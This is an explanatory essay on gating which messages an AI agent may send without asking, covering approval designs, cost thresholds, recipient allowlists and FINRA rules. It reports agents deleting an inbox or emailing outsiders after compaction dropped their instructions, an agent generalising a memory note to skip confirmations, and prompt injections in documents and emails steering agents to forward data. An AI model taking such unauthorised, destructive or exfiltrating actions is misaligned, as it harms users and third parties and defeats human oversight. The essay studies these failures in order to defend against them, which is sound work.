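# Which messages an AI agent may send without asking: permission by recipient, channel and content

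## What a send gate does and how messages can be sorted

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions for a user through software tools, such as an email account or a company's chat system. A send is a call to the tool that delivers a finished message. A send gate checks the message before delivery and gives one of three outcomes: allow, which delivers the message at once; ask, which holds it until a person approves or rejects it; and never, which refuses it. Auto-send is delivery without a person approving that particular message.

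Commercial assistants already have gates of this kind. In August 2026 9to5Google reported that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could send, reply to and forward Gmail messages for paying users, and that by default it asks for approval before each of these actions. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude may retrieve mail without asking, but the tools that write or delete need approval. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators set each action of a connected service to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", which are the same three outcomes under other names. It suggests, for example, letting Claude search and summarise email but not send any. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings under which ChatGPT asks before every action, asks before every action except reading, or approves low-risk actions by itself.

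Anthropic's settings apply to a kind of action, so a lunch invitation and a contract get the same treatment. To treat them differently, a designer has to sort messages into tiers, which are classes of messages that all get the same outcome. Designers disagree about how to sort them. Some would have the agent ask before every message. Others would sort by recipient and channel, or by content. Still others rely on standing rules, which are approvals the user gives in advance for a described kind of message, or have a model judge the risk of each message.

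### Enforced rules and prompt instructions

A designer can put the rule "ask before you send" in the prompt, which the model reads before it acts, or in ordinary code outside the model that intercepts every call to the send tool. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls the prompt version "Pretty Please" enforcement because the model may or may not follow the request. She blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Enforcement in code comes from older computer security. One piece of software intercepts the action, another compares it with the stored rules, and the first then blocks the action or lets it through. The comparison runs the same way regardless of what the model has read or whether it follows its instructions.

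Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has both kinds of rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, and instructions in the prompt affect what Claude tries to do but not what the program permits. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a more specific rule later in the order would give a different result. If email rules worked the same way, a rule against all mail to outside addresses would override a rule that allows mail to a particular client. A deny rule that names a whole tool also hides the tool from the model, so the model cannot try to call it.

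The difference matters most in long sessions. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting in February 2026, then watched it delete her inbox while she ran to her computer to stop it. Yue blamed compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When a session approaches the limit of how much text a model can take in at once, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Her small test inbox had never triggered this, but her real one did, and the summary left out her instruction. She was not certain that this fully explained what happened.

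Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent then deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction helped, but the agent still violated it in 13 of 100 sessions.

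That experiment concerned deletion, but *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) also tested rules on sending, including a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Across seven models and nine tasks, no model broke a rule while its full text was in view, but 30% of runs broke one after compaction. For the ban on outside email, the violation rate rose by 62 percentage points. Chen had set the summaries to be very short, which makes losses more likely, and two of the seven models were barely affected. In a smaller test with three models, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing text that the software preserves, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule was given as a user's instruction. A designer who must rely on a prompt can therefore make the rule safer by putting it in the system message, though the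 model still has to comply.

A permission given in prompt text can also come to cover more than the user meant. *The Memory Trap* describes a user who tells an agent, about one scheduled job, "you don't need to confirm with me on this".

*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports a case in which an agent saved a general note to skip confirmation for destructive and irreversible actions. In all ten runs with that note in memory, an agent given a quite different task cancelled an appointment that someone needed. It did so in none of the runs without the note.

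A send gate that requires permission must record exactly what the person approved. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build* do this with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the content and the recipients. The approval applies only to that fingerprint, works once and expires after fifteen minutes. If a recipient changes before the message is sent, the software rejects the send and prepares a new request. It does not treat silence as permission.

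Such checks can make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small fixed checks on an agent's actions raised the share of tasks it completed, because the blocked actions would have corrupted records that the rest of the task needed. But code can enforce only rules that a designer can state precisely. It can apply "no mail outside the company's domain" by comparing two strings of text, while "nothing that would embarrass us" requires judgement, so the gate has to use a model or a person. Baracaldo accepts a model's fallible judgement for vaguer rules like this and objects to it only where a firm check was available.

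### The properties a gate can use

A gate can look at four properties of a message.

- **Recipient.** The software can compare each address with an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted addresses, domains or channels. It can test whether the person is a known contact, someone the user has already dealt with, or an external recipient, which means anyone outside the user's organisation, including guests in its chat channels.
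- **Channel.** A direct message, a staff channel and a public page may carry the same words to very different numbers of readers.
- **Content.** This covers the text and the attachments: personal data, confidential material, prices, promises.
- **Origin.** The user may have asked for the message, or the request may have come from something the agent read.

Origin is the property that is hardest to see in a finished message. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that must summarise a vendor's document and email the summary to its user, but the document contains a line telling the agent to send internal data to an outside address. Such planted text is called a prompt injection, and it is one reason for a gate to check where an address came from. The call to the email tool looks ordinary whether the agent is following the user's request or the planted text,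 so the gate needs a record of which messages and documents led to the call.

### When asking is worth its cost

The argument for treating messages differently goes back to Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or prepared the appointment without asking. Mutlu, in teaching slides on the paper, calls these options wait, ask and act.

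Horvitz chose among acting, asking and waiting by expected utility, the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. Acting is best if the user wants the service and worst if the user does not. Asking lies in between because it prevents an unwanted action but wastes a little time when the user would have said yes. The best option therefore depends on how likely the user is to want the service. The program waits if that probability is below a lower threshold, acts if it is above an upper one, and asks if it is between the two. LookOut's users could set both thresholds. One of Horvitz's design principles is to take into account "potentially bothering a user needlessly".

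At a send gate the uncertainty is about a finished message, and a simpler rule will do, though it does not appear in Horvitz's paper. Let p be the chance that the message is wrong, L the loss if a wrong message goes out, r the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of asking. Sending without approval costs p × L on average. Asking costs c, plus the errors that the reviewer overlooks, (1 − r) × p × L. Asking is cheaper when

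**r × p × L > c**

Two cases with illustrative numbers show how much messages can differ. In both, r = 0.6 and c = $0.50, about a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour.

- A reply to a colleague, with p = 0.002 and L = $20, gives 0.6 × 0.002 × 20 = $0.024. Asking would cost about twenty times what it saves, so the gate should send.
- A first email to a stranger, with p = 0.01 and L = $500, gives 0.6 × 0.01 × 500 = $3. The gate should ask.

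Asking is worthwhile when the error rate p exceeds c ÷ (r × L), which is about 4.2% for the colleague and about 0.17% for the stranger. The content of the message matters as well as the recipient. If the reply to the colleague carried a file whose exposure would cost $5,000, p × r × L would be $6 at the same p of 0.002, which is more than c, so the gate should ask.

The inequality separates messages the agent may send without asking from those it must ask about. Identifying messages it should never send takes a second comparison, which corresponds to Horvitz's lower threshold. Refusal makes sense when a message is worth less than the burden of asking plus the damage the reviewer would miss.

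Other work on checking also weighs the effort of a check against the loss from a missed error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer look for errors in financial statements, counting a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600 minutes. Since a full check caught every error, it was worth doing when the error rate was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. When the researchers told the reviewer that the rate was 5%, which made checking only slightly better than not checking, it made the full check in 54% of cases. *Queue & AI* (2026) models human reviewers with a queue of AI drafts. In its model, the threshold for review rises with the cost of the reviewer's time and falls with the loss from a missed error and the effectiveness of review.

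The rule treats r and c as fixed, but both vary. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a tired reviewer catches less, so a gate that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks seldom. The burden of asking, c, depends on what else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and proves that no ranking of questions worked out one agent at a time is optimal, because each question delays the others. The model covers requests for missing information, but approvals take up the same person's attention.

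Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's model deals with single decisions, whereas an agent's early mistake in a long task can spoil every later step. In their study of 48 participants, confirmation at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with confirmation only at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred it. Sending a message is closer to Horvitz's single decision than most of what an agent does, but a message that reports the result of twenty earlier steps has a higher p than its wording would suggest.

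### Ten messages

The ten messages below are test cases for every way of sorting. They were picked for variety, not frequency, so how many of them a gate holds does not show how often it would interrupt a real user.

| No. | Message | Recipient | Channel | Content that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary to the user herself | The user | Email or chat | Whatever the summary draws on |
| 2 | A meeting time to a colleague | One colleague | Email or chat | A date and a time |
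| 3 | A salary spreadsheet to a colleague in another team | One colleague | Email or chat | Pay data |
| 4 | An update drawn from an internal-only document | Staff, and two contractors as guests | Staff chat channel | Material meant for staff only |
| 5 | A reply promising a delivery date | A long-standing client | Email | A commitment |
| 6 | A draft contract | The same client | Email with attachment | Contract terms |
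| 7 | A first email to a new supplier | An external recipient with no earlier contact | Email | An opening enquiry |
| 8 | A notice to customers | 60 external recipients | Email | One text, with any mistake repeated 60 times |
| 9 | A public post | Anyone | Public account | A statement in the user's name |
| 10 | An "away until Monday" reply | An unknown sender | Email | The user's absence |

For several of the messages, the recipient and the content suggest different decisions. The salary spreadsheet (3) stays inside the organisation but contains pay data, while the email to the new supplier (7) goes to a stranger but may only request a price list. A gate that checked only recipients would hold the email and release the spreadsheet, and one that checked only content would probably do the reverse. The update in the staff channel (4) also goes to two guests, who are easy to overlook. The table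 has no column for origin because any of the ten messages could start with the user or with text the agent has read. For instance, the agent might send the contract (6) because the user asked for it, or because it read a request in an email that appeared to come from the client.

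## The case for asking before every message

The simplest send gate holds a message whenever the agent calls a tool that would deliver it, until a person approves or rejects it. It holds all ten messages in the table, even the summary the agent writes for the user herself.

### Reasons for a single rule

The main argument for asking before every message is that nobody can reliably take back a sent message. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup, but the recipient of a misdirected email may read and forward it before the sender notices. *Safety and approvals*, from the French AI company Mistral, tells users of the company's agent, Work, that pressing the stop button may be too late, and that they should treat an action as done once it has reached the external system.

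OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong recipient. A mistake that nobody can undo may still be trivial, though. OpenAI's example of a very minor harm is a typo in a sent email.

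An agent that sends a message also speaks for the person whose name is on it. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* recommends that an agent ask immediately before it sends, posts or otherwise represents the user to a third party. The user's original request does not count as approval for this, although it can be enough for uploading a file, or for passing on sensitive data if the user approved that specific use. Treating messages more strictly makes sense because a request to write to someone rarely settles what the message will say. A user who tells the agent to let the client know when the order will arrive (5) has agreed to a reply but has not seen the date in it, and the client will still hold her to that date.

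The third attraction is that a single rule is easy to understand and check. The user knows that nothing goes out without her approval. The gate only has to detect that the agent is trying to send something, so it cannot misclassify a guest as a colleague or miss the pay data in a spreadsheet. Planted text cannot move a message into a tier that needs no approval, because no such tier exists. An auditor can compare the log of delivered messages with the log of approvals to find any message that was sent without approval. If the gate sorted messages into tiers, the auditor would also have to check that each one was in the right tier.

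Even so, the designer needs a complete list of the ways an agent can send something. A new calendar event can email its guests, and a comment on a shared task can notify everyone who follows it. Mistral addresses this with a broad rule in Work, which asks before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in an external system. That includes accepting an invitation or creating a GitHub issue, as well as sending an email.

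### What the user sees

Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across Microsoft's office programs, asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams, the company's chat service. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* describes a preview of the content for emails, Teams messages and meetings, so the user can read the message itself. For some other actions, she gets a summary. Requests for actions that Cowork rates as medium or high risk also carry a risk indicator, but an email needs approval even if it is rated low risk.

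In Microsoft's Cowork, the approval button names the action, such as "Send" or "Post", and another option shows the technical details of the call. If the user cancels, Cowork skips that action and continues with the rest of the task. When several requests are waiting, the user can approve them all at once. The user can also turn off prompts for similar actions in the same conversation, which moves Cowork from asking every time towards standing rules.

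Work offers similar choices: continue, decline, or always allow. Mistral advises users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination before they continue. They can also open each earlier step to see which tool the agent used and the tool's input and output. This helps when a message looks harmless but its source material is the problem, as may happen with the update drawn from an internal document (4).

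Microsoft plans to give the same control to people who build their own agents in Copilot Studio. Builders will be able to turn on a switch for each tool of each agent (Microsoft, 2026). A call to that tool will then pause until a person approves it, approves it for the session or denies it. The request will appear in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams. On 1 September 2026, Microsoft's roadmap still listed the switch as in development, with general availability planned for that month, so this does not show that customers have it yet.

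### Agents that may only write drafts

A stricter design takes away the agent's ability to send. The agent writes a draft, which the user can edit before sending it herself from her own mail program. In the send gate's terms, the outcome for every send by the agent is "never". Cowork's email skill can save drafts, according to Microsoft, but it can also send email, so Cowork is not draft-only. With settings like Anthropic's, an administrator could come closer to this design by blocking the send action and allowing drafting, if the connected service treats them as separate actions.

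Draft-only agents have a security advantage. A prompt injection may change what the agent writes, but the agent cannot send it. The user also has no approval prompt to click through out of habit, though she can still send a draft she has barely read.

Restricting an agent to drafts works only if it has no other way to send. An agent that controls a browser can send email from a webmail page even without an email tool. Microsoft explains that Cowork, for example, can work in the user's own browser on sites where she is already signed in. A designer who wants a draft-only agent would have to block sending through the browser too.

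Drafts also make longer tasks awkward. If the agent must write to a supplier, wait for the price and then update a budget, it cannot continue until the user has sent the email. It may not know whether she sent it, unless it can read her sent mail.

### When the model has to remember to ask

The Copilot Studio switch works outside the model. Microsoft calls it a "deterministic guardrail" that operates independently of the agent's instructions, so a model that fails to ask for approval still cannot make the call. Work attaches its approval settings to individual functions, such as the one that sends an email.

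Holding every message for approval is harder when the agent operates a screen. OpenAI tells developers that such a model returns clicks, keystrokes and scrolls, which the developer's code carries out. A click on Send has the same form as any other click, so the code can't hold it for approval without determining what is on the screen.

OpenAI trained Operator to ask before it finalised actions such as purchases and emails. In one of the company's examples, a user told Operator to send an email requesting a password reset. Operator wrote the email in Gmail but still asked before sending it.

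OpenAI used 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action to measure how reliably Operator asked before acting. Its average recall was 92%, meaning it failed to ask in 8% of the cases where it should have. The average covers email and other risky actions, so the figure for email alone could be higher or lower.

OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. If the model asks 92% of the time, the user would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes she sees to achieve that reduction. At the 60% catch rate assumed in the earlier examples, confirmations would prevent only about 55% of all the model's mistakes.

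On email sites, OpenAI gave its agent Operator a safeguard called watch mode, which paused it automatically if the user became inactive or left the page. This did not depend on the model asking for approval, but the user had to keep watching, which is more demanding than approving a finished message.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports the newest comparable figures. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models, scored 0.99 on confirmations for high-stakes communication, 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for a general category. Four earlier models had scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on high-stakes communication and between 0.91 and 0.94 on the general category, so neither score shows a clear improvement. The tests differ from Operator's, so the gap between Operator's 92% and Sol's 99% does not measure progress. It is also unclear whether high-stakes communication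 includes ordinary emails, such as a meeting time for a colleague (2), which an agent required to ask before every message would also have to confirm.

OpenAI puts the rules about when to ask in the system message, where developers can adapt them and the company can change them quickly. In Chen's experiments, a rule placed in the system message survived compaction.

Two months later OpenAI published harder tests that recorded what went wrong rather than how often the model asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes workplace tasks in email, messaging and other programs. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy, the text that tells the model when to ask. The table shows the results alongside the earlier confirmation scores.

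| Model | Confirmation score, high-stakes communication | Unauthorised external communication, without policy | Unauthorised external communication, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.99 | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.99 | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Sol had a nearly perfect confirmation score, yet it communicated with outsiders without authorisation in 8.4% of the harder tests, even when it had the policy. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so that rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The results still show that a model with a high score on one set of tasks may fail to ask in more confusing ones. A gate in code would have held any of these messages sent through a tool it covered, but a person would still have had to notice what was wrong.

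Astra did much better than the older models, and it had most of that advantage before it received the policy. The policy did not lower Astra's rate of data exfiltration (the transfer of data to people who should not have it), which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents based on Astra that follow up by email, text message and Slack. It wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and revised it after early testing exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI reports that the changes mitigated these problems in the scenarios it tested, including some in which the user had told a dot never to ask permission. A written policy is easy to revise, but OpenAI had to find each weakness before it could write a rule against it.

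### What the waiting costs

Holding all ten messages for approval helps with some much more than others. Reviewing the customer notice (8) once can stop a mistake from reaching 60 people. When asked about the salary spreadsheet (3), the user might notice that the colleague works in another team. Previewing the staff update (4) helps less, because she could read every word and still forget that two contractors are in the channel.

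If the user is away, she won't approve the "away until Monday" reply (10) until Monday, when it is no longer true. The meeting time (2) may also be out of date by the time she reviews it. Asking her to approve the summary to herself (1) has almost no benefit, since she has to read it to approve it and then receives the same text by email.

Critics of asking before every message object mainly to the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a tired reviewer catches fewer problems. Requiring approval then makes the user responsible for messages she has not really checked.

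Defenders reply that a well-designed request takes little effort. If it includes a full preview, the user can see what she is approving without opening another program. If the agent saves its messages as drafts, she can deal with them together when convenient. Cowork's approvals are less flexible, because a task that needs the user's input stops until she responds.

OpenAI advises developers to have the agent finish all safe work first and ask only when the next step carries a risk. The agent may group several imminent actions into one request if each is well defined, but should not include later steps that are still unclear. The notice to 60 customers could therefore need one approval instead of 60.

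In the earlier cost comparison, asking before sending an ordinary reply to a colleague saved an average of $0.024 and cost $0.50, assuming approval took a minute. If a preview cuts that to five seconds, the cost falls to about $0.04. That is still more than asking saves, so a gate that could reliably recognise such a reply should send it without asking.

The case for asking before every message is stronger when the software cannot distinguish an ordinary reply from one that carries a file whose exposure would cost $5,000. If each approval takes a minute, holding all such replies is worthwhile only if at least 8% carry such a file. If each takes five seconds, the threshold falls to 0.3%, or about one in 340, assuming the user still catches 60% of errors. If she catches only 10%, the threshold is 3.8%, or about one in 26.

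## The case for deciding by recipient and channel

The simplest way to cut approvals is to stop asking about messages to people the user already works with. Supporters of sorting by recipient would send those messages at once and hold messages to anyone else for approval. They argue that the harm from a wrong message depends mostly on who receives it, and that ordinary code can check an address more reliably than software can judge what a text means.

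A colleague who receives the wrong file usually has the same duty of confidentiality as the sender and will probably delete it if asked. A stranger has no such duty, and may even have planted the instruction to send the file. An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent has to get it to an address he can read, which is normally outside the organisation. Holding all mail to new outside addresses can therefore stop the theft even if the planted instruction goes undetected.

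### From the user to the public

A gate that sorts by recipient puts people in order of increasing risk. A typical version has six tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Her own addresses | Allow |
| Colleagues | People in her organisation, but not guests | Allow |
| Known contacts | Outsiders she has already dealt with | Allow, or ask in a cautious organisation |
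| New outsiders | Everyone else with an address | Ask |
| Large groups | Lists and mailings above a set size | Ask |
| The public | Anyone who can open the page | Ask or never |

Known contacts are the hardest tier to define. An address book may contain people the user has never written to, while a test based on past replies leaves out a client she has only telephoned. When identifying known contacts, the gate should ignore messages the agent sent without approval. Otherwise a single such email could turn a stranger into a known contact, and every later message to him would go out without approval.

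A project list with three colleagues on it belongs in the tier for colleagues, so the tier for groups covers only large ones. A public post has no list of recipients to check, so the gate has to classify the channel instead, usually from the tool the agent called and the account or page it named.

### Checking every address

For an email or a chat message, the gate can work in five steps.

1. Collect every address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields.
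2. Replace each mailing list, group or chat channel with its members.
3. Put each recipient in a tier.
4. Apply the strictest tier found to the whole message.
5. Ask if any recipient is still unknown, including a list whose members the software cannot see.

Suppose the agent writes to nine colleagues and puts a new supplier in Bcc. The gate treats the message as mail to a new outsider and holds it for all ten recipients. It should not drop the supplier and send the rest, because the user may have wanted the supplier to receive it.

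Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, publishes sample code for a strict version of this check. The code converts each To, Cc and Bcc address to lower case, takes the domain after the last "@", and rejects the whole message if any domain is missing from the allowlist. It compares the complete domain, whereas a search for "yourcompany.com" anywhere in the address would also accept someone@yourcompany.com.example.net, which belongs to somebody else. Nylas says that most agents in production need only one or two domains, their own company's and the customer's. The sample doesn't check who is on a mailing list, so a list at an approved domain passes even if some of its members are outsiders.

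Developers can also have Nylas's servers block listed recipients, including those in Bcc and in the "envelope", the delivery addresses mail servers use, which can differ from the ones the reader sees. These server rules still work if the developer's own code has a fault. However, a blocklist lets through any address that nobody thought to add, which an allowlist would stop.

With either kind of list, the agent can still choose the wrong person at an approved company. To check for this, Nylas recommends a trial of at least 14 days in which the agent writes messages and chooses recipients but the code sends nothing. Someone then reads the log, and if even one message would have gone to the wrong person, the agent is not ready. A clean log doesn't rule out occasional errors, because at 20 messages a day a 14-day trial covers 280 messages, and finding no errors in 280 is still compatible with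 an error rate of about 1%.

A reply allows a stricter check, because the original message shows who should receive the answer. Nylas advises developers to have their code copy the recipients from that message's From and Reply-To fields, so the agent supplies only the text. Planted instructions then cannot add an address, but they can still affect what the agent writes, and an attacker who sent the original message will receive the answer.

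Tiers need volume limits too, because an agent stuck in a loop can send hundreds of messages to people it is allowed to write to. Nylas suggests starting with 50 sends an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox. Its sample counter counts sends, not recipients. If the agent sent the customer notice (8) as 60 separate emails, the hourly limit would stop it after 50, when most customers had already received the mistake. If it sent one email with 60 addresses in Bcc, the counter would record one send. The gate therefore needs a separate limit on recipients, applied before the first message is sent.

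### Recipient rules in Google's and OpenAI's products

Google Workspace Studio lets users build flows, which are automated sequences of steps in Google's office programs. Google's *Require approval for flows* describes a setting for steps that share data outside the organisation, such as sending a message to an external group or adding content to a file. Administrators can choose among three options:

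- **Always** makes the user approve each such step before the flow continues.
- **Let user decide** is the default. Google plans to let users approve a step once, approve it permanently or refuse it, but for now this option works exactly like "Always".
- **Never** means that the step never needs approval, so the flow shares the data at once. This is the opposite of the "never" outcome at a send gate, which refuses the message.

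At present, the default setting requires approval for every external step but for no internal messages. Once Google makes the planned change, users will be able to give permanent approval, so the default will protect organisations less. Google sets approval for custom steps and outside connectors to "Never" because both features are off by default. An administrator who turns them on should check their approval settings too.

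OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes a firmer control for business customers, called parameter constraints, which limit the values a model may put into a tool call. An administrator can restrict the "to" field of an email tool to addresses at approved domains, or allow the agent to share files only with people at the company's own domain. The model can see the constraint before it acts, so it can explain the problem to the user and help her change the request. Code enforces the rule even if the model ignores it. OpenAI's example covers only the "to" field, so if the email tool also has Cc and Bcc fields, the administrator needs to restrict those too.

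Google's setting requires the user's approval for messages to outsiders, while OpenAI's constraint blocks messages to anyone outside the approved domains. Blocking suits an agent that answers employees' questions about holidays and has no reason to write to anyone else. For the user in the ten examples, a list containing only her company's domain would block the reply to the client (5), the contract (6) and the first email to the supplier (7), even if she wanted to send them.

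Even when a constraint allows a message, OpenAI has ChatGPT ask for confirmation before it writes to an external system. An organisation could combine a domain limit with one of the looser approval settings described earlier, so that any message automatically sent by mistake would at least go only to approved domains.

### Rules for one task and for incoming text

A list of domains treats every address at a company the same, whatever the agent is doing. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system, Conseca, that writes new rules for each task. A model writes them from the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as contact addresses and file names. It does not read the contents of incoming emails, so text planted there cannot change the rules. Fixed code then checks each of the agent's actions against the rules.

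In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent emails from work. The rules let it send email only from Alice's account, only to work.com addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They also forbid it to delete anything. The developer can show Alice these rules before the agent starts, so she would approve the task once instead of approving each message.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They also tried to make the agent forward messages about urgent security problems by putting that instruction in an email.

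| Rules | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The planted email told the agent to forward the messages to an address at work.com, so an allowlist of company domains would have let them through. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her email. Conseca could block this because sorting email does not require forwarding it. With Conseca, the agent could forward the messages only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in her urgent emails.

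This was a small test with invented tasks and one planted email, and newer models would probably complete more tasks. Conseca also depends on a model to write good rules. In some of its failures, it blocked a step that the task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the agent then made no progress.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) also uses lists of trusted addresses and channels, but to decide whose incoming text the agent may rely on, not who may receive a message. In the paper's tests, the trusted sources included the user's own address, every address at her company, some outside contacts she had chosen, and the members and private channels of her Slack group.

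When text comes from any other source, the software replaces it with a label such as "#DATA0". The main model receives only the label, and a second model with few permissions reads the text. If the main model tries to put the labelled text into an email, the software alerts the user. So the agent can send Alice a schedule from a trusted calendar without an alert, but it needs approval to send her a summary of news from the web.

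Kim and colleagues compared this with an agent that raised an alert at every tool call. Across 97 office tasks, alerts fell from 399 to 144, and no attack succeeded with either design. They counted an attack as stopped whenever an alert appeared, because the user might refuse, so the result depends on users reading their alerts. The protected agent completed fewer tasks, about 62% compared with 81% for an ordinary agent, mostly because the models handled the labels badly.

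A designer who uses one list of trusted people to decide both whom the agent may write to and whose instructions it may follow may therefore grant more permission than intended. The user may be happy for the agent to write to her client, but an email in the client's name should not necessarily be able to make the agent send out the contract (6).

### Direct messages, groups and channels

Chat services add a difficulty because one reply may reach one person or several hundred. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox, works through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. OpenClaw's *CLI commands* distinguishes direct messages, groups and channels, and lists checks an organisation can run on its settings, including one for groups open to anyone and one for groups where the agent may respond without being mentioned by name.

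According to documentation from February 2026, OpenClaw's send policy can block outgoing messages by service and type of chat. The example policy blocks all messages to Discord groups and allows everything its rules do not mention. With this setup, an administrator who adds a service and forgets to write a rule for it would let the agent send messages there freely.

PraisonAI, another agent framework, shows the safer arrangement. The example in its *send policy* lets the agent send messages only to a named operations channel and to "origin", the conversation it is answering. PraisonAI warns developers to include "origin", since without it the agent cannot reply to the person who wrote to it. Allowing "origin" resembles Nylas's rule for email replies, but a group conversation may include silent members whom the user has not noticed.

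Other settings control who can start the agent. According to OpenClaw's *access control*, an administrator can require approval for each new person who sends a direct message, and can limit the agent to listed groups. An agent normally answers in the conversation where someone addressed it, so these settings also affect where its messages appear.

A designer can also restrict what the agent can read in a group. The openskynet documentation, which reproduces OpenClaw's page on groups, describes a setup in which the agent has all its tools in direct messages but only messaging tools in groups. In a group, the agent cannot read the user's files, so it cannot fetch a salary spreadsheet and post it. The protection is incomplete because the agent may already have private information in its memory.

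### How brokerage firms decide

Employers faced the same question about their staff long before AI agents. FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, bases its answer largely on the number and kind of recipients. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sets out the rule for written messages, including electronic ones:

- **More than 25 retail investors within 30 days.** A qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, must approve the message before the firm uses it. A retail investor is anyone who does not count as an institution.
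- **25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days.** The firm must supervise this correspondence, but the rule does not require approval of each message in advance.
- **Institutional investors only.** The firm writes its own review procedures. If these do not require review of every message before use, the firm must train its staff and check that they follow the procedures.

The rule covers some obvious workarounds. Because the count covers 30 days, a firm cannot avoid approval by sending the same offer to 20 people at a time over three days. It also cannot treat a message as institutional if it has reason to believe someone will forward it to a retail investor. Institutional communications exclude internal messages, but FINRA defines "internal" narrowly. Training material for brokers at an affiliated company does not count as internal, which is a stricter rule than many software designers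 would apply to guests in a staff channel.

The need for advance approval also depends on content. A message to more than 25 retail investors does not need it if the message neither makes a financial or investment recommendation nor promotes the firm's products or services. If the 60 customers in the notice (8) were retail investors, a message offering a new fund would need approval, but one announcing a change of office hours would not. The rule also exempts posts in interactive online forums, even though these may have a very large audience.

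In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026), FINRA proposes to replace the fixed requirement and have each firm decide which categories of retail message need approval before use. Firms would consider eight factors, including the complexity of the product, the experience of the person who prepared the message, the medium, any performance figures and whether the message recommends something. FINRA says the present requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because of their speed and volume and partly because the correct treatment depends on how widely a message will be distributed and what it promotes.

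According to Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review*, FINRA would have to file the change separately with the Securities and Exchange Commission and get its approval. The 25-investor threshold therefore still applies. The threshold is a good precedent for counting recipients over a period instead of per message, but a weaker one for deciding by recipient alone, because the existing rule already has exceptions for content and FINRA wants firms to consider more factors.

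### Agents that write to strangers

A sales agent's job is to write to people outside the company whom it hasn't contacted before, so an allowlist would block nearly every message it needs to send. Nylas therefore advises developers of such agents to drop the domain check and rely instead on volume limits, human approval and software that detects unusual recipients.

Nylas suggests asking for approval at the first contact with a new domain. If an agent writes to one prospect at each of 100 companies and then sends each of them two follow-ups, a person has to approve only the 100 first emails out of 300 messages. That removes two-thirds of the approvals, but the remaining ones are the most repetitive. The rule also fails for personal addresses, because once someone has approved a first email to one Gmail user, the agent can write to any other Gmail user without asking.

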